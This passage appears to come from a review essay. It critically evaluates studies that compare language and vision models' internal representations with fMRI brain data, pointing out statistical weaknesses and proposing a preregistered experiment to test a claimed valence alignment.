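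Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match to the brain plays a critical role in linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that brain activity during reading depends partly on grammar and word meaning, so a model that can no longer predict this activity has lost some of that information. Removing the ability to predict readers' ratings of the words might do the same damage. Shuffled brain images can't rule this out, because they contain no usable information about the text. A better control would replace the brain data with these ratings or a simple property like word rate.

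### Training experts for separate brain systems

A more specific prediction is that specialising a model should improve its match to one brain system more than to others. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, used either a prompt or further training on suitable text to turn each of three language models into six "experts", for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They then used each expert's vectors to predict fMRI responses to stories or sentences.

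For each brain region, they ranked the six experts by how much better each predicted activity inside the region than outside it. Their main measure is

displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching experts,

which is 0 by chance and 2.5 if every matching expert comes first. With a prompted version of Llama and one of the three datasets, every matching expert came first or second, and the displacement was 1.56. It was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significant in 12. The average was 0.55.

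Sourati and colleagues chose the layer and other settings by trying a range of them, which accounts for part of this displacement. When they applied the same selection to experts with shuffled labels, the average displacement was 0.31, more than half of the figure with the real labels. The rest is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002).

The controls also make the result more convincing. Training on pirate English and other odd styles made the models differ from one another nearly four times as much as the experts did, but the differences did not follow the predicted pattern across regions. Giving a model only a domain's vocabulary usually worked worse than telling it to be an expert, although for Qwen3 the vocabulary worked as well or better on two of the three datasets.

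However, the effect is very small. Averaged over all participants, the matching expert's correlation with brain activity was only about 0.001 higher than the other experts', and in the largest dataset Llama's accuracy over the whole brain hardly changed. The regions come from a database that links brain locations to terms used in published studies, so calling a region "social" also relies on the reverse inference that Poldrack criticised. The experiment shows that specialisation moves the vectors in a predictable direction, but not that an expert's latent space is organised like the brain system it matches.

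### Training a model towards human data

Training a model on human data can make it match people better, but its score on similar data then no longer tests the original latent space. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* trained three Qwen3-VL models on human odd-one-out choices, with written reasons based on the 66 human dimensions. Their accuracy rose from 52–55% to 56–57%, against a noise ceiling of 69%. The test trios were new but came from the same dataset and task.

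The study also looked for improvement in a separate set of fMRI recordings, which is a better test. But before mapping the change in each part of the brain, it replaced all negative changes with a value close to zero, so the map can't show where the match got worse. Even if the true changes were all zero, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ would produce a positive average of 0.40σ after this step. The study describes the negative values as negligible but doesn't report them, so readers can't check.

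Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, tested whether the effects of training on brain data carry over to people's choices. They trained image models to arrange 150 object categories more the way fMRI responses do. The models also moved closer to the brain data for 50 categories left out of training. The models' accuracy in predicting other people's odd-one-out choices rose from 43.7% to 49.9%.

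This transfer is good evidence that the brain recordings contain information relevant to similarity judgements. It also implies that the models' original latent spaces lacked this information or gave it too little weight. The brain data separated living from non-living things clearly, so much of the gain might come from learning that one distinction. Training a second copy of each model on the labels "living" and "non-living" instead would show how much the brain data add beyond that distinction.

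### Patients with damaged connections

Researchers can't edit a person's brain the way they edit a model, but they can study people whose brains have changed. *Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used data from stroke patients to investigate why CLIP matches the visual cortex well.

They first compared CLIP's image encoder with two networks of the same architecture: ResNet-50, which learned from category labels, and MoCo, which learned from images alone. In four fMRI datasets, CLIP explained activity in a region important for recognising objects beyond what the other two explained. This advantage was greater in the left hemisphere, where language areas usually lie. It could come from language or from CLIP's very large training set.

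The 33 patients had damage to the connections between visual and language areas, but not to the visual region itself. They looked at grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each is typically red. A scan of the brain's fibres showed how intact the connections were. After adjusting for the total amount of damage, the more intact the connection to the left angular gyrus, a language area, the better CLIP matched the patient's visual activity (r = 0.41) and the worse MoCo matched it (r = −0.50). The corresponding connection in the right hemisphere showed no such relationship (−0.12 for CLIP and 0.12 for MoCo).

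Every patient saw the same pictures and the models were the same, so the size of CLIP's training set can't explain why CLIP matched some patients better than others. This makes the result more informative than another comparison of average scores.

The result is still a correlation across patients, because nobody assigned the strokes at random. With 33 people, a correlation of 0.41 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.66. The team also examined connections to five other language areas and found no significant effect, and testing several connections makes it more likely that one will show an effect by chance. Fourteen pictures of food are also a narrow sample. Patients with a damaged connection may have found it harder to recall an object's usual colour. The activity in their visual cortex could then differ because of what they were thinking about, even if language doesn't change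 how they see the object.

### A published claim about emotional valence

Rothermel, Daftarian and colleagues (2024), in *On the cognitive alignment between humans and machines*, make a much broader claim. They used fMRI data from four people who had viewed more than 9,000 images, and a very deep VAE (VDVAE), an image generator with many layers of latent codes. They fitted linear maps between the codes and the brain data, and examined whether these maps captured the emotional valence of the images. They report three findings:

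- The latent space matched the brain responses of all four people, with r about 0.4.
- Changing psychologically relevant dimensions in either the model or the brain data had highly consistent effects on both sides.
- A linear map did at least as well as polynomial maps of up to the fifth degree.

They conclude that the results suggest "a universal cognitive alignment" between people, and between people and models.

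The correlation supports a decoding claim. A VAE learns to reconstruct pictures, so its codes contain information about colour, brightness and layout. If pleasant pictures tend to be brighter or greener, these properties could produce some or all of the match. The result also concerns the valence of the images, not a viewer's mood. The linear map's success could mean that the relationship is linear, or that the data were too noisy to fit a polynomial's many extra weights.

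Changing recorded brain data doesn't change what any participant sees or feels, so the second finding isn't causal evidence. With linear maps, the agreement can follow entirely from correlations in the original data.

To see why, let z be an image's latent vector, and let the fitted map predict the brain response Bz. Let a·z be the valence read from the model, and w·y the valence read from a brain response y. Rescale the latent coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and choose a to have length 1. Moving z by δ along a raises the model's valence by δ. The valence read from the predicted brain response changes by

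w·B(z + δa) − w·Bz = δ(w·Ba).

Across the original images, the covariance between the two valence values is

Cov(w·Bz, a·z) = w·Ba.

The effect of the change is therefore δ times a covariance that the researchers could have calculated beforehand. If both formulas can predict the same valence ratings, this covariance will almost certainly be positive.

For example, let a·z = z₁ and w·Bz = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂. The two values correlate at 0.8. Adding 2 to z₁ raises the model's valence by 2 and the predicted brain valence by 1.6 for every image. Both values would rise by the same amounts if the formulas measured only brightness.

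The same argument applies to a linear map C from brain data to latent vectors. Adding δe to the brain data changes the predicted latent vector by δCe, whatever the original response was. Maps for different people also give consistent effects whenever their predicted valence values already correlate. With a smooth nonlinear map, the result holds approximately for small changes.

This kind of agreement adds no evidence beyond the correlation unless it depends on a new measurement, such as people's reactions to pictures generated from the changed codes.

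### An experiment that could refute the claim

A decisive experiment would use the fitted map to make predictions about pictures nobody has seen yet. Training a VAE doesn't fix its axes, so the valence direction has to come from human ratings.

1. Fit the valence direction and each of the four people's brain maps on the existing data, then freeze them.
2. Choose a control direction that is uncorrelated with valence. It should change the pictures as visibly as the valence direction does, and the maps should predict an equally large change in brain activity, but no change in valence.
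3. Encode 200 new photographs and move each code up and down along both directions. This gives four versions of each photograph.
4. Scan the same four people while they view the new pictures. Ask 40 other people how pleasant each picture makes them feel, and show each of them only one version of any photograph.
5. Before collecting any data, publish the predicted changes and the smallest effect that would count as support.

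The main result is the difference between two effects:

D = (valence up − valence down) − (control up − control down).

Suppose the model predicts a D of 0.5 standard deviations in the ratings, and the researchers count the prediction as supported only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 0.25. If D varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval for 40 people extends about 0.16 on either side of the average. If the true effect is 0.5, an experiment would meet this criterion nearly nine times out of ten. If the whole interval lies below 0.25, the prediction fails. The brain data need a similar criterion, such as a minimum correlation between the predicted and observed changes in each person.

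If both directions changed the ratings equally, people would be responding to the editing rather than to valence. If the ratings changed as predicted but the brain activity didn't, the latent space would contain a useful valence direction, but the map to the brain would be wrong. To test whether brightness and colour explain the effect, researchers could also show people versions of the photographs in which only those two properties change, by the same amounts as along the valence direction.

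Even a clear success would show only how pictures affect people. To test whether the brain formula w·y also tracks a viewer's mood, the researchers could show the four people a frightening or a dull film before a set of unaltered photographs. If the viewers reported feeling worse after the frightening film but w·y stayed the same, the formula would be measuring the content of the pictures, not how the viewer feels.
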